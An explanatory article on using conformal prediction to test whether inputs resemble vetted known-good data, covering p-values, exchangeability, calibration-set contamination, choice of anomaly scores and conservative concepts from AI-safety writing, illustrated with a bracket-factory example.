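# Conformal prediction as a test of whether an input resembles known-good data

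## What it means to require that an input resemble known-good data

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put an error guarantee on a predictive model's output, regardless of the model or the distribution of the data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s on, mostly to determine how far one can trust a predicted label. It can also turn a collection of examples that people have checked and found good into a rule that accepts new inputs resembling them and flags the rest. There is a bound on how often the rule flags an input that does belong with the good examples, but not on how often it misses one that doesn't.

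Such a rule is needed because trained models give an answer even when an input is unlike their training data. A typical image classifier assigns a probability to each of its classes, and those probabilities add up to one, so some class ranks highest even when the picture shows none of them. In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then gave it mushrooms, so none of its possible answers was right. Similarly, a control policy learned from recorded demonstrations outputs an action in every state, including states that no demonstration visited.

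Suppose a factory photographs each metal bracket it casts, and a classifier uses the photograph to sort the bracket into one of three sizes. The factory has thousands of photographs of sound brackets, all approved by inspectors, but almost none of defective ones, because defects are rare. A new defect may also look nothing like earlier ones. If a cracked bracket comes down the line, or someone drops a glove on the belt, the classifier still outputs a size. The factory wants a check in front of the classifier, built only from the photographs of sound brackets, to decide whether that output is worth using.

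### From a score to a rank

The photographs of sound brackets are the *known-good data*, examples that someone has vetted as acceptable and that represent the inputs the system should accept. A *novel input*, also called an out-of-distribution input or an outlier, is one that does not come from the distribution that produced the known-good data.

The check starts from a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher the more unusual an input looks. It could be the distance from a new photograph of a bracket to the nearest photograph of a sound one, or the output of an off-the-shelf anomaly detector. The score has no natural scale, so a 7.4 alone doesn't tell us whether a bracket is unusual. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that anomaly detectors are often very good at ranking inputs, but practitioners pick thresholds by intuition or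 by eye, without knowing how many normal items a given threshold will flag by mistake.

Conformal prediction fixes this by comparing the score with the scores of sound brackets that were not used to fit the scoring model. The factory splits its known-good photographs in two, fits the scoring model on one part, and uses the other n photographs, the *calibration set*, only to set the threshold. Without the split, the comparison would be unfair, because a model tends to score its own training examples as more typical than new ones, so a sound new bracket would look odd beside them. Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, discusses the same mistake when predicting a number and describes it as breaking the symmetry between the old examples and the new one.

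Write s₁, …, sₙ for the calibration scores and s(x) for the score of the new input x. The *conformal p-value* of x is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : s_i \ge s(x) \,\}}{n + 1}$$

The p-value is the new score's rank among the calibration scores, counted from the most unusual and divided by the total number of scores, including the new one. Calibration scores that tie with the new score are ranked ahead of it, which raises the p-value and makes the new input look more typical. The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the new input itself and keeps the p-value above zero. If 12 of the factory's 999 calibration photographs score at least as high as the new bracket, the bracket is the thirteenth most unusual of 1,000, and its p-value is 13/1000, or 0.013.

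The factory also chooses a *level* α, the highest acceptable chance of flagging a sound bracket. The rule flags an input when its conformal p-value is at or below α, so the system may act on an input only if its p-value exceeds α. This requirement is called the *in-distribution constraint*. The bracket above goes to a human inspector if α is 0.05, but the classifier sizes it as usual if α is 0.01.

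This relies on one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. A sound bracket is then equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, so it lands among the most unusual 5% at most 5% of the time. The same argument applies to other objects and sensors, and it holds even if the scoring model is poor.

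Exchangeability can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a change in lighting. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the example of a team that collects its calibration images in the morning and runs the system in the afternoon, when the light has changed. If this happened at the factory, the rule could flag well over 5% of sound brackets. In a sense the rule would be working, since the afternoon photographs do come from a different distribution, but an inspector would still have to clear the sound brackets it flagged.

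A p-value of 0.013 does not mean a 1.3% chance that the bracket is sound. To calculate that chance, the factory would have to know how common defects are and how they tend to score, and it has data on neither. A high p-value is also weaker evidence that a bracket is sound than it looks. A p-value of 0.6 means that the score is ordinary, but brackets with hairline cracks will also get ordinary p-values if the score does not react to those cracks. Even a score from a random number generator would satisfy the guarantee, since the rule would flag no more than 5% of the sound brackets on average, but it would also flag no more than 5% of the cracked ones.

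Angelopoulos and Bates used conformal prediction to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages. They calibrated the rule on non-toxic comments only, used the output of an existing toxicity model as the score, and set α to 0.1, which limits the expected share of non-toxic comments flagged to 10%. The rule caught 70% of the toxic comments. The procedure guarantees the 10% limit in advance, but they could learn the detection rate only by testing the rule on comments already known to be toxic.

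Papers differ on whether a high or a low score means unusual. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses low scores for unusual inputs, so it counts the calibration scores at or below the new one. Flipping the sign of the score turns its formula into the one above.

### A different unknown from the usual one

Most writing on conformal prediction concerns labels. The standard example of Angelopoulos and Bates starts with an image classifier and a calibration set of about 500 labelled images that were not used in training. The score of an image and a label is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. For a new image, the method outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability chosen in advance, say 90%. The set tends to have one label for an easy image and several for a hard one. When the unknown is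 a number, the method outputs an interval. In the simplest version that Tibshirani presents, this is the model's estimate plus or minus a margin taken from its errors on the calibration set.

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking to build a label set. It pairs each candidate label with the new image, computes the score, finds where that score ranks among the calibration scores, and keeps the label unless the rank is extreme. Tibshirani remarks that each candidate in effect gets its own informal p-value. A label set therefore comes from one test per candidate, while the check on the brackets is a single test that uses no label.

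Requiring that an input resemble known-good data tests the input itself. Using a label set means assuming the input is valid, because the set's guarantee covers a new pair of image and label from the same distribution as the calibration pairs. For a real bracket, the factory could get the set {small, medium} and know that sets built this way contain the true size nine times out of ten. A glove has no true bracket size, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, and the set might contain one size, all three or none.

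Fern and colleagues tested whether an empty label set could serve as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. They held some classes out of training, built label sets for inputs from those classes, and tracked a measure that is zero when the set has one label and negative when it is empty. For a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on handwritten digits, the measure fell below zero, as hoped, but they called the result "far from perfect". From this and the mushroom experiment, they concluded that standard conformal prediction does not reliably detect "unknown unknowns", meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data. These were small early experiments, and they concern label sets rather than tests of the input itself. But the limitation doesn't depend on the size of the experiments, because nothing in how a label set is built makes it tend to be empty when the input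 is foreign.

They proposed fixing this by running two tests in series. The first is a conformal test that uses an anomaly detector's score to decide whether an input is "known" or "unknown". Only inputs judged known go on to the second test, which assigns labels, and the rest raise an alarm. The factory's check before its size classifier follows the same structure.

### Where the method comes from

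The oldest precursor of conformal prediction is the tolerance region, which Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey developed in the 1940s. A tolerance region is computed from a sample and contains, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population. Bates and colleagues give the example of a region that contains at least 80% of the population with 99% confidence. Computing an upper tolerance limit on the scores of sound brackets is already close to the check described above. Angelopoulos and Bates, who tell the history at some length, call the mathematics of tolerance regions and conformal prediction quite close.

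Modern conformal prediction traces back to Moscow, where Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov and worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. An entry is atypical in a precise sense if a very short computer program can single it out, as with a lone 1 in a long run of 0s. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this idea later became the nonconformity score. Vovk, Gammerman, Vladimir Vapnik and Craig Saunders developed the framework between 1996 and 1999, and the first paper appeared in 1998. At that point the method had to refit the model for every new input and every candidate label. In 2002 Vovk, Gammerman, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou introduced the version that splits the data and fits the model once. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman.

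Accounts differ on when someone first applied the method to inputs rather than labels. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits work by Rikard Laxhammar from 2014, while *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection* (2024) goes back to 2010. The earlier date looks right, judging by the title of Laxhammar and Falkman's 2010 paper, *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*, which looked for ships that moved strangely. Their 2015 paper introduced the split between training and calibration, so the system doesn't have to recompute every score each time a new track arrives. They kept the calibrated alarm rate from the parent method. In *Anomaly Detection*, a chapter in a book on conformal prediction, Laxhammar lists this rate among the key properties of both versions and adds that how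 well they classify still depends on the choice of score.

Fern and Dietterich brought the idea into AI safety with a project at Oregon State University, which they presented at a workshop on beneficial AI in January 2017. They wanted guarantees on the detection of unknown unknowns, a more ambitious goal than bounding false alarms, both for classifiers that encounter new classes and for policies that reach new states. Bates and colleagues (2021) then worked out what happens when one calibration set is used for many new inputs, a case that earlier work had mostly not addressed. Later applications include autonomous vehicles and, recently, language models. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which is about interpreting agents built on language models, uses the same p-value to measure how well a new input aligns with reference data.

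### The order of the steps

The factory has to build its check in a particular order, because each step needs examples that the earlier steps have left untouched.

1. Collect the known-good data and split it. Laxhammar and Falkman warn that accurate detection may take a fairly large set, representative of all possible normal behaviour. If every photograph shows brackets from one mould, sound brackets from a second mould may well set off alarms.
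2. Choose a score and fit it on the training part only. All the freedom is here, and so is nearly all the power to catch anything.
3. Score the calibration set, pick α, and fix the threshold. If the engineers dislike the result and go back to adjust the score until the calibration photographs look better, the calibration set has become training data and they need a fresh one.
4. Test the finished rule on further sound brackets, to see whether the false-alarm rate comes out as promised, and on whatever cracked brackets and stray gloves the factory can find, to see what the rule catches.
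5. Put it to use, which means deciding what happens to a flagged input. The bracket can wait for an inspector. A controller in the middle of a manoeuvre may have nobody to hand over to, and Fern and colleagues ended their 2017 slides on that problem, asking what "safety action" should follow an alarm and how anyone could prove the combined system safe.

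## Assembling the known-good data

The factory already has thousands of photographs that its inspectors approved. Calling them known-good implies both that they come from the population the camera will see in use and that every bracket in them is acceptable. The guarantee relies only on the claim about the population. The p-value is calculated from scores and the number of calibration examples, and the formula doesn't include whether a bracket can hold its load.

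### Typical and good come apart

Suppose the factory's metal supplier has shipped a brittle alloy for two years, and nobody has noticed because the inspectors judge brackets by eye. Every calibration photograph then shows a brittle bracket. The next brittle bracket looks like those, so it gets an ordinary p-value and goes out to a customer. A sound bracket with coolant splashed on it may get the lowest p-value of the week, even though it only needs wiping.

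A better score would not catch the brittle bracket, because the bracket comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes the general problem while comparing conformal tests with tests of an explicit statistical model. A conformal test checks whether a new observation resembles the reference data, not whether a model of those data is correct. If the model is wrong about the old and new data in the same way, the conformal test cannot detect the error. The factory would have to test the alloy by some means other than photographs, such as deliberately breaking a few brackets.

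Harm can also depend on facts that the input doesn't contain. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy groceries at the owner's usual shop, the payment is typical, and only the identity of the person holding the card makes it fraud. The claim that the examples are acceptable therefore rests entirely on the vetting. It helps to record what the vetting covered, such as "inspectors looked for cracks", because calling the examples "good" claims much more.

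### When collected data are not exchangeable

Exchangeability makes the claim about the population a fairly strict one, and ordinary ways of collecting data break it.

Say the factory takes its calibration photographs from 50 video clips, each showing a different bracket moving along the belt, with 20 frames per clip. The p-value formula then uses n = 1,000, even though frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture. In the extreme case where all the frames of a clip get the same score, there are effectively only 50 calibration scores, and a new sound bracket outscores all of them with probability 1/51, or about 2%. When it does, the formula gives a p-value of 1/1001. If the factory had set α to 0.1%, it would flag sound brackets about twenty times as often as it intended.

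The factory can solve this by treating each clip as one example and scoring it by its most unusual frame. This leaves n = 50 and guarantees that at most a share α of sound brackets will set off an alarm at any point on the belt. The same method works for the trajectory of a robot or a ship. The alarm can sound before a clip ends, because the clip's highest score passes the threshold as soon as any frame's score does. If the factory only cares about single photographs, it can draw one frame at random from each clip, and the guarantee then covers a random frame from a new clip.

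Repeated users cause a similar problem. If a bank calibrates a fraud check on card payments and a few customers made most of them, those customers' habits count many times over. The bank can instead draw one payment per customer. It should also keep all of a customer's payments on the same side of the split between training and calibration, or the scoring model will have trained on habits that reappear in calibration. With one payment per customer, the guarantee covers a payment from a randomly chosen customer rather than a randomly chosen payment. If heavy users also have unusual habits, the share of all payments flagged could be well above α.

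With a convenience sample, the trouble is that somebody collected the data where collecting was easy. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) deals with a version of this in particle physics, where the calibration events come from one range of masses and the search happens in another. In a simulation with no new particle present, stretching the scores by 25% between the two ranges raised the false-alarm rate from the promised 5% to about 10%. The correction is to weight each calibration example by its likelihood ratio w, meaning how many times more probable it is in use than in the calibration data:

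$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

With the correct weights, the false-alarm rate in the simulation fell to about 4.5%, and it stayed close to 5% when noise made the weights inexact. If 90% of the factory's calibration photographs come from the day shift and 10% from the night shift, but both shifts make the same number of brackets, a day photograph gets weight 0.5/0.9 and a night photograph gets 0.5/0.1, so each night photograph counts nine times as much as a day photograph. If there are no night photographs, weighting cannot help, and the factory has to take some.

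The weights are usually unknown and have to be estimated from data, preferably data not used for calibration or testing. If the recent inputs used for this estimate include novel ones, the weighting can partly shift what counts as normal toward them, which makes them harder to detect.

When the groups are known in advance, calibrating each one separately is simpler. In another simulation from the physics paper, scores rose steadily across six groups. Pooling the groups gave a false-alarm rate that looked right overall, but the average p-value of ordinary inputs ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest, instead of 0.5 in each. Calibrating each group separately fixed this. However, the groups must be chosen before anyone looks at the scores, and each input can be ranked only against examples from its own group.

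Filtering after collection is easy to miss because it feels like good hygiene. Suppose an engineer deletes the blurry photographs from the calibration set, but the camera on the belt goes on taking blurry ones. Blurry photographs tend to get high scores, so deleting them lowers the threshold, and the rule flags too many sound brackets. The engineer can leave the blurry photographs in, or apply the same blur test to every new photograph before it reaches the conformal test. The blur test has to judge each photograph by a fixed standard. "Keep the sharpest 90%" won't do, because it has no clear meaning for one new photograph. (Drift after deployment is a separate problem, since no amount of care in collection prevents it.)

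### Dividing the data

The split into training, calibration and test examples should be random, but by whole clip or whole customer where examples come in bunches.

More training data improves the score, and more calibration data allows smaller p-values. With n calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input gets when it scores higher than every calibration point. For 99 points, that minimum is 1%. If the factory sets α to 0.5%, the rule will never flag anything. It will still meet the false-alarm guarantee, and no error message will appear.

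Rounding also matters when n is small. With 149 calibration points and α at 1%, the rule flags an input only if it outscores all of them, because ranking second out of 150 gives a p-value of 1.33%. Without ties, the actual false-alarm rate is 1/150, or 0.67%, so the factory detects less than it could at the 1% rate it allows. It is better to choose n so that α(n + 1) is a whole number, as with 99, 199 or 999 points at the 1% level. A high-confidence guarantee for one particular calibration set takes more data than this. Once n is large enough, extra examples are probably more useful in training, where they can improve the score.

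### Getting more out of scarce data

With only a hundred or so good examples, setting half aside for calibration leaves only about fifty for training. In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) studied three ways to use every example for both.

- Leave-one-out trains n models, each on all the examples but one, and scores the missing example with that model.
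- The cross-conformal method does the same with blocks of examples. With ten blocks, it trains ten models and scores each block with the model that didn't train on it.
- The bootstrap method draws many random samples from the examples, with replacement, and trains a model on each. It scores an example with the models whose samples happened to miss it, and combines their scores, for instance by taking the median.

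All three give one calibration score per example, so with n examples the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Each comes in two versions. The one that takes less computation trains a final model on all the examples and uses it to score new inputs, so the new score and the calibration scores come from slightly different models. The other keeps all the models and compares each calibration example's score with the new input's score from the same model.

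Hennhöfer and Preisach tested these methods on eight datasets with three anomaly detectors, drawing 25 sets of normal examples from each dataset and pairing each set with 100 test sets. They flagged inputs in batches, using a procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate at or below 10%. On small datasets, the gains over the ordinary split were large. With a nearest-neighbour detector on a dataset of 223 records, the ordinary split caught 7% of the outliers, leave-one-out with retained models caught 60%, and the bootstrap with retained models caught 64%. On a dataset of 683 records, the figures were 35%, 77% and 77%. The split did badly on the smallest dataset partly because it left at most 56 calibration points, so its p-values could not fall below 1/57, and flagging inputs in batches often requires smaller ones.

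The advantage didn't appear in every test. With a different detector, an isolation forest, the bootstrap with retained models caught 19% of the outliers on one small dataset, while the split caught 23%. On a dataset of 6,435 records, the bootstrap with retained models caught 40% and the split caught 39%.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee. In the split method, the scoring model trains on neither the calibration examples nor the new input, so they are interchangeable. Here the known-good examples help train the models that score other known-good examples, while the new input trains none of them. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations and rely on experiments to support them. The results were mostly good, but on one dataset the bootstrap version, which needs less computation, had a false discovery rate of 18.9%, clearly above the intended 10%.

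For leave-one-out with retained models, the chance of flagging a single new in-distribution input has a provable bound, as long as the training method ignores the order of its examples. The proof treats the n known-good examples and the new input as players in a round-robin tournament. Each pair is scored by a model trained on all the others, and the higher score wins, with a tie counting as a loss for both. The rule flags the new input only if it has at most α(n + 1) − 1 losses. Every match between two players with that few losses gives at least one of them a loss, and counting these matches shows that there are fewer than 2α(n + 1) such players. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 players, so the chance of flagging it is below 2α. This is twice the usual bound, and it doesn't cover the version that needs fewer resources, which relies on the model changing little when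 one example is dropped. With a few hundred examples, the extra detection seems worth the weaker bound, but with several thousand there is little reason to give up the exact guarantee.

### Outliers among the known-good examples

Vetting is never perfect, so a few cracked brackets will slip into the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes the test too cautious about flagging outliers rather than breaking its guarantee.

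The reason is that outliers tend to have high scores. If a cracked bracket takes the place of a sound one in the calibration set, and scores higher than the sound one would have, then the number of calibration scores above a new input can only stay the same or grow. P-values go up and the rule flags fewer inputs of every kind. Let the calibration set contain n₀ in-distribution examples and n₁ outliers, and let F be the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that

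$$P(\text{an in-distribution input is flagged}) \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\bigl(1-\alpha-F\bigr)$$

The test is conservative when F is below 1 − α, meaning that outliers exceed the threshold more than a share α of the time. A reasonably accurate score meets this condition unless someone has chosen the outliers to look ordinary. In a simulation in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, 5% contamination lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.9% when the nominal level was 5%.

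The effect of contamination reverses when the outliers score lower than the in-distribution examples, because they then fill the bottom of the ranking and make a new input look more unusual than it is. Even if every outlier scores below the threshold, so that F = 1, the inequality limits the false-alarm rate to at most α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). With 5% contamination, a 1% level becomes at most about 1.05%.

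The physics paper warns that the rate can also exceed α if outliers get into the data used to train the score. Bashari and colleagues contaminated the training and calibration data equally in their experiments, and the standard test stayed conservative. These two results are compatible because, as long as the training and calibration examples are separate, the inequality holds for any score that training produces, so the same small ceiling on the excess applies. Contaminated training data does make the score worse at ranking outliers above everything else, and therefore worse at detecting them.

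Contamination mainly makes the check miss bad inputs. Suppose the factory's 999 calibration photographs include 50 of cracked brackets, all of which score above every sound bracket. At α = 1%, the rule flags an input if it scores above the 10th largest calibration score, which belongs to a cracked bracket. A new cracked bracket of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the cracked ones, so the rule catches it with probability 10/51, about 20%. If the calibration set held only the 949 sound brackets, the rule would catch it every time. A new sound bracket that scores below the cracked ones has a p-value of at least 51/1000, so false alarms disappear, and an engineer who monitors only false alarms would think the check was working well.

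Nine outliers instead of 50 would have done no harm, because the 10th largest score would still belong to a sound bracket. Even with 50 outliers, setting α to 6% would catch every cracked bracket of this kind and flag only about 1% of sound ones, but the factory would have to know about the contamination to have a reason to choose that level.

### Cleaning the calibration set on a small budget

Simply deleting the highest calibration scores would repeat the filtering mistake, since some of them belong to sound but odd-looking brackets. In Label-Trim, a method proposed by Bashari and colleagues, an annotator first labels the m highest-scoring calibration examples, and only the real outliers are removed.

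They tested it on three tabular datasets and six image datasets, using 100 random splits of each and a limit of 50 labels. For the images, ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 were in-distribution, and the outliers came from six other collections, such as handwritten digits and textures. The training set had 2,000 images and the calibration set had 3,000, with the same share of outliers in both. At α = 1%, the averages over the image datasets were as follows.

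| Calibration set | False alarms with 1% outliers | With 3% | With 5% | Detection with 5%, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples labelled, outliers dropped, the rest unused | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed (not feasible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

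Deleting suspicious examples without labeling them catches the most outliers, but only because it exceeds the promised false-alarm rate. Using 50 labels to build a small clean set catches none, because 50 examples cannot give a p-value below 1/51. Label-Trim, which uses the 50 labels on the most suspicious examples, achieves most of the improvement that a perfectly clean set would give. Detection rates are still modest. With street-number images as the outliers and 5% contamination, the rule caught 14% of them before cleaning and about 26% after Label-Trim, and would have caught about 30% if every outlier had been removed from the known-good data.

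The proof that Label-Trim approximately keeps its level requires m to be at most α(n + 1), which is 10 labels for the factory's 999 photographs at the 1% level. Removing the 10 highest-scoring cracked brackets raises the chance of catching a new one from 20% to 19/51, about 37%. With 50 labels the factory would remove all the cracked brackets and catch every new one of that kind, but the theorem doesn't cover that many. The image experiments also used 50 labels, above the theorem's limit of 30 in that setting, and the false-alarm rate held. That is encouraging, but nobody had designed those benchmark outliers to defeat the score.

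Sometimes the factory has a small set of photographs it trusts completely and a large set it doesn't, perhaps bought from another plant. It can start by computing p-values for the photographs in the large set against the trusted ones, because a surplus of very small p-values suggests outliers. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) turns this into a formal test of whether an offered dataset contains too many outliers.

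*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to use both sets without having to trust the large one. Its rule flags an input if a test against the trusted set alone would flag it at level α, or if a test against the pooled data would flag it at level α and the trusted-set test would flag it at a slightly looser level, α + ε. Any flagged input would therefore be flagged by the trusted-set test at level α + ε, so the false-alarm rate stays within α + ε however bad the extra data are. With 49 trusted photographs and α and ε both at 1%, the trusted-set test could never flag anything at 1% by itself. Under the combined rule, the factory can flag a bracket that outscores all 49 and has a pooled p-value of at most 1%, and the worst-case false-alarm rate is 2%.

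## Choosing a score for how unusual an input is

The factory can use any nonconformity score, as long as it fixes the score before looking at the calibration set. The bound on false alarms comes from the ranking, so the choice of score affects only which inputs the rule flags. Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) illustrated this in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* with 20 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves. They estimated the density (how thickly the numbers lie around each value) by placing a small bump on each number and adding up the bumps, using three different bump widths. Every width gave a region with the promised coverage. But when the bumps were too narrow or too wide, the region was larger than necessary, which makes a foreign input more likely to fall inside it and go unflagged.

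A score can be worse than a random one at detecting unusual inputs. If cracked brackets tend to score lower than sound ones, a rule at the 5% level will catch fewer than 5% of them, though the false-alarm rate will still look correct. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms doesn't change which inputs are flagged.

### Common scores and their blind spots

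A simple score is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example, written x₍ₖ₎:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

A nearest-neighbour score works for good data of any shape. With k = 1, a single cracked bracket among the training photographs makes similar cracked brackets look normal, and a larger k protects against this. The score's weak point is how it measures distance. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, a sound bracket slightly to the left may differ more from the training photographs than a centred bracket with a hairline crack. Rare kinds of sound bracket also get high scores because they have few neighbours.

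For this reason, engineers often measure distance between *features*, the numbers f(x) that a trained network computes from a photograph. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training features:

$$s(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu)$$

Suppose the two features are a bracket's width and height, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm and a correlation of 0.9. A bracket that is 2 mm too wide and 2 mm too tall scores 4.2, but one that is 2 mm too wide and 2 mm too short scores 80, because good brackets almost never vary that way. This score treats the good data as a single oval cloud. If two moulds produce two separate clouds, the mean may fall in the gap between them, and a bracket that resembles neither mould's output then gets the lowest score. With labelled data, using one distance per class avoids this. The score also misses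 anything the network discards, and a network trained to sort brackets by size may well discard signs of cracks.

An estimated density p̂ handles the gap between the moulds correctly. The score is −log p̂(x), and the bump method used by Lei and colleagues gives

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{m h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_j}{h}\right)$$

for m training examples with d measurements each, where K is the shape of the bump and h its width. The number of examples needed for a good estimate grows steeply with d, so for photographs people use neural networks that learn a density, called deep generative models. These have a serious flaw as scores, described below.

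Reconstruction error uses an encoder E, which compresses the photograph into a few numbers, and a decoder D, which tries to rebuild it:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

An encoder and decoder trained on sound brackets may rebuild a cracked bracket without its crack, and the difference between the original and the rebuilt version raises the score. But the score stays low for any unusual input they can rebuild accurately. For example, principal component analysis rebuilds an input from the few directions in which the good data vary most. If one of these directions is overall length, the method can rebuild a bracket of five times the usual length perfectly and give it a score of zero.

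One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the good examples. A one-class support vector machine scores an input by ρ − Σⱼ aⱼK(xⱼ, x), a learned cutoff minus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map good examples close to a fixed point c, and its score is ‖φ(x) − c‖². Because the network trains only on good examples, it may also map unusual inputs close to c, and in the worst case it maps every input to c. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and gives high scores to inputs that end up alone after only a few cuts, so it detects an extreme value in one measurement better than an odd combination of ordinary values.

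### The smallest region that holds the good data

Each score, together with its threshold, defines a region of inputs that the rule accepts. If two regions both hold a share 1 − α of the good data, they produce equally many false alarms, and it seems sensible to prefer the smaller one. For good data with density p, Lei and colleagues give the smallest such region as a *density level set*,

$$C = \{\, x : p(x) \ge t \,\}$$

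with t chosen so that C holds exactly 1 − α. To see why, take any other region that holds the same share. It must leave out part of C and make up the lost probability with points outside C. The points it leaves out have density at least t and the points it adds have density below t, so the additions take up more volume than the omissions free.

The estimate of p doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because it only ranks the points, and calibration then chooses the cut. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (Ohn, 2026) studies the related problem of building a region for an unknown response given some known facts. In that setting, errors in the estimated density spoil the region's shape only where they swap points across the cut. If the estimate is off by at most r everywhere, the wasted volume is at most of order r², apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. A method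 that learns a small region without estimating a density, such as one that fits the smallest ellipsoid around the data, can also supply a score. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) describes how to conformalize such methods by building a nested family of regions. An input's score is the position in the family of the smallest region that contains it.

But a small region is the best detector only if novel inputs are equally likely to turn up anywhere. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the optimal score under this assumption. If novel inputs have density q, the best score is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and this reduces to the density score when q is constant. The factory doesn't know q, and it has no particular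 reason to believe that defects are equally likely anywhere.

The guess also depends on how the factory records its measurements. Suppose sound brackets have a square hole whose side is spread evenly between 1 and 3 mm. Every side length in that range has the same density, so no hole looks more unusual than another. If the factory records the hole's area A instead, the density is 1/(4√A), which falls from 0.25 at 1 mm² to 0.083 at 9 mm². A 10% rule based on area will flag the largest holes, even though the brackets haven't changed.

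### Covering the burritos and little else

AI safety researchers also want a small region, because they worry that a system will stretch a concept to cases its designers never had in mind. In a talk called *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines showing an AI five burritos. He wants a rule that covers the five burritos and as little else as possible, rather than the simplest rule that separates burritos from everything else. The rule should still leave enough room for the AI to make a new burrito that isn't a molecular copy of an old one. This is often called a *conservative concept*.

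Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, quotes the talk in *Open-Category Classification* and proposes training for this directly. Turner's classifier can label an input "unknown" as well as assign it to one of the usual classes, and it is penalized more as the share of input space it assigns to known classes grows. A second penalty, on complexity, stops it from shrinking each class to a contorted shape around the training examples. A commenter on the post points out that the first penalty should be added to the training loss. If it multiplied the loss, the classifier could reach a total of zero by labeling every input unknown.

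Volume is easy to compute for a decision tree on discrete inputs, because one can count the inputs that reach each leaf. For neural networks, Turner suggests compressing the inputs and probing for the outer surface of each class in the compressed space. The work this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Turner leaves experiments for later.

A density score with a conformal threshold pursues nearly the same goal. The held-out examples address Yudkowsky's second condition, since the threshold must be loose enough to accept a share 1 − α of burritos that the scoring model has never seen. Five burritos are too few, though. Even if all five were used for calibration, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, so a rule at the 5% level would accept every input. That rule needs at least 19 calibration burritos before it can reject anything. A person can manage with five because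 they already know which differences between burritos matter, and conformal prediction does not supply that knowledge.

### When the most normal-looking input never occurs

Density can be a misleading score when inputs have many dimensions. For example, an input might consist of 1,000 independent measurements, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance itself is close to √1000, or 31.6. About 99% of inputs lie between 29.8 and 33.4 from the centre. However, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical point. With density as the score, the centre therefore gets a p-value of 1, the least unusual result possible, even though inputs anywhere near it practically never occur.

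This happens because there is almost no space near the centre. Only about 0.004% of the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball lies within 99% of its radius. (Turner's plan to probe only the outer surface relies on the same geometry.)

The theorem about the smallest region still holds here. The smallest region that contains 95% of the data is a ball of radius 32.8. Cutting out its core, up to a distance of 29.8, would reduce the volume by less than one part in 10⁴⁰, so minimizing volume gives practically no reason to exclude the core. Keeping the core would be harmless if novel inputs were spread evenly, since hardly any would land there, but every photograph taken with the lens cap on may land there.

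### What happened with image models

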